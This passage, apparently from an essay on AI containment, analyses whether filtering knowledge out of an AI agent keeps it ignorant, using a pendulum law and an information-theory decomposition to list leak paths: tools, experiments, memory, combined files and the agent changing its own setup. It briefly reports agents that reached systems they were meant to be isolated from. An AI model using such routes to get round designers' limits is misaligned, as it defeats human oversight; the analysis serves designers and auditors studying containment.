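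Tools can give an agent the knowledge that was withheld from it. A search engine can bring any page on the internet into its context. Code interpreters are a less obvious source, but many come with physics libraries that already contain the withheld law, and an agent that knows mechanics can simulate a pendulum in a few lines of code. An auditor also has to test whether the tools reach only what they should. In 2026 several developers disclosed that agents they had meant to isolate had reached outside systems.

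The information bound rules out learning the law in a sealed simulation only if nothing in the simulation depends on that law. A real workshop does not meet this condition, because every hanging lamp and cable is a pendulum. An agent with a camera could learn the law by watching lamps swing on cords of different lengths, even if it could not control them.

No study tests whether a filtered language model can recover withheld knowledge through experiments, so the evidence is indirect. King's Robot Scientist recovered parts of a yeast pathway that its builders had withheld, and language models now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting. Reducing the quality of an agent's instruments protects withheld knowledge only if the designers also limit the number of readings. For example, an agent whose clock shows only whole seconds can time 100 swings of a pendulum and divide by 100, which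 gives the period to within about a hundredth of a second. Doing this for the three lengths in the first section takes about ten minutes in total.

**Memory.** If the designers wipe the agent's memory every five minutes, it can't finish those 300 swings in one session. A stored note or a weight update after deployment would let it continue. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often leave out of their notes what they later need, but here the agent only needs to record a small table of three lengths and three periods.

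### When the restriction would hold

The six paths can be combined in one equation. Let Z be the law that pendulums really follow, out of several that the agent can't rule out in advance. Let W be its weights, M the memory it brings from earlier sessions, C everything that documents, people and tools put into its context, and O everything it observes in its environment, including the results of its experiments. The chain rule for information gives

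I(Z; W,M,C,O) = I(Z;W) + I(Z;M | W) + I(Z;C | W,M) + I(Z;O | W,M,C).

None of the four terms can be negative, so the agent has no information about the law only if all of them are zero. Excellent filtering makes the first term small but doesn't reduce the other three.

The conditions after the vertical bars matter because an input that reveals nothing alone can reveal the law when combined with other data. Suppose one file lists the periods from ten trials and another lists the lengths in the same order. An auditor who checked the files one at a time would approve both, but an agent with both files could infer the law. Designers therefore have to judge each new input together with everything the agent already has.

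A restriction may work without keeping the agent completely ignorant. If eight laws are equally plausible and the agent gets one yes-or-no answer, it can guess the right law at most a quarter of the time. After three answers it can be certain. A restriction can therefore still work despite a small leak if the agent can't add to what it learned, so limits on the number of readings and on memory matter as much as the filter.

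Information alone doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can hold a fact in its weights without having worked it out. With that allowance, a restriction on a subject holds under these conditions:

1. The agent cannot derive the subject from its permitted knowledge with the computing time it has.
2. No document, person, tool or other agent within its reach supplies the missing part.
3. Its observations and experiments reveal too little about the subject, even when it repeats and combines them.
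4. Notes and later updates do not let it accumulate more than one session allows.
5. Nothing the agent can do changes the first four conditions, for example by opening a connection or obtaining a better instrument.

The conditions must all hold at once, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If the designers were 95 per cent sure that they had closed each of the six paths, and their possible mistakes were independent, they could be only about 74 per cent sure that they had closed all six.

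For the pendulum law, an agent that knows mechanics violates the first condition before it runs any experiment, and an agent with a string and a clock violates the third within minutes. To restore both conditions, the designers would have to remove mechanics from the agent's training and deny it access to anything that swings and any way to measure time. They could do this for an agent that translates poetry, but not for one that designs bridges, because that work requires mechanics.
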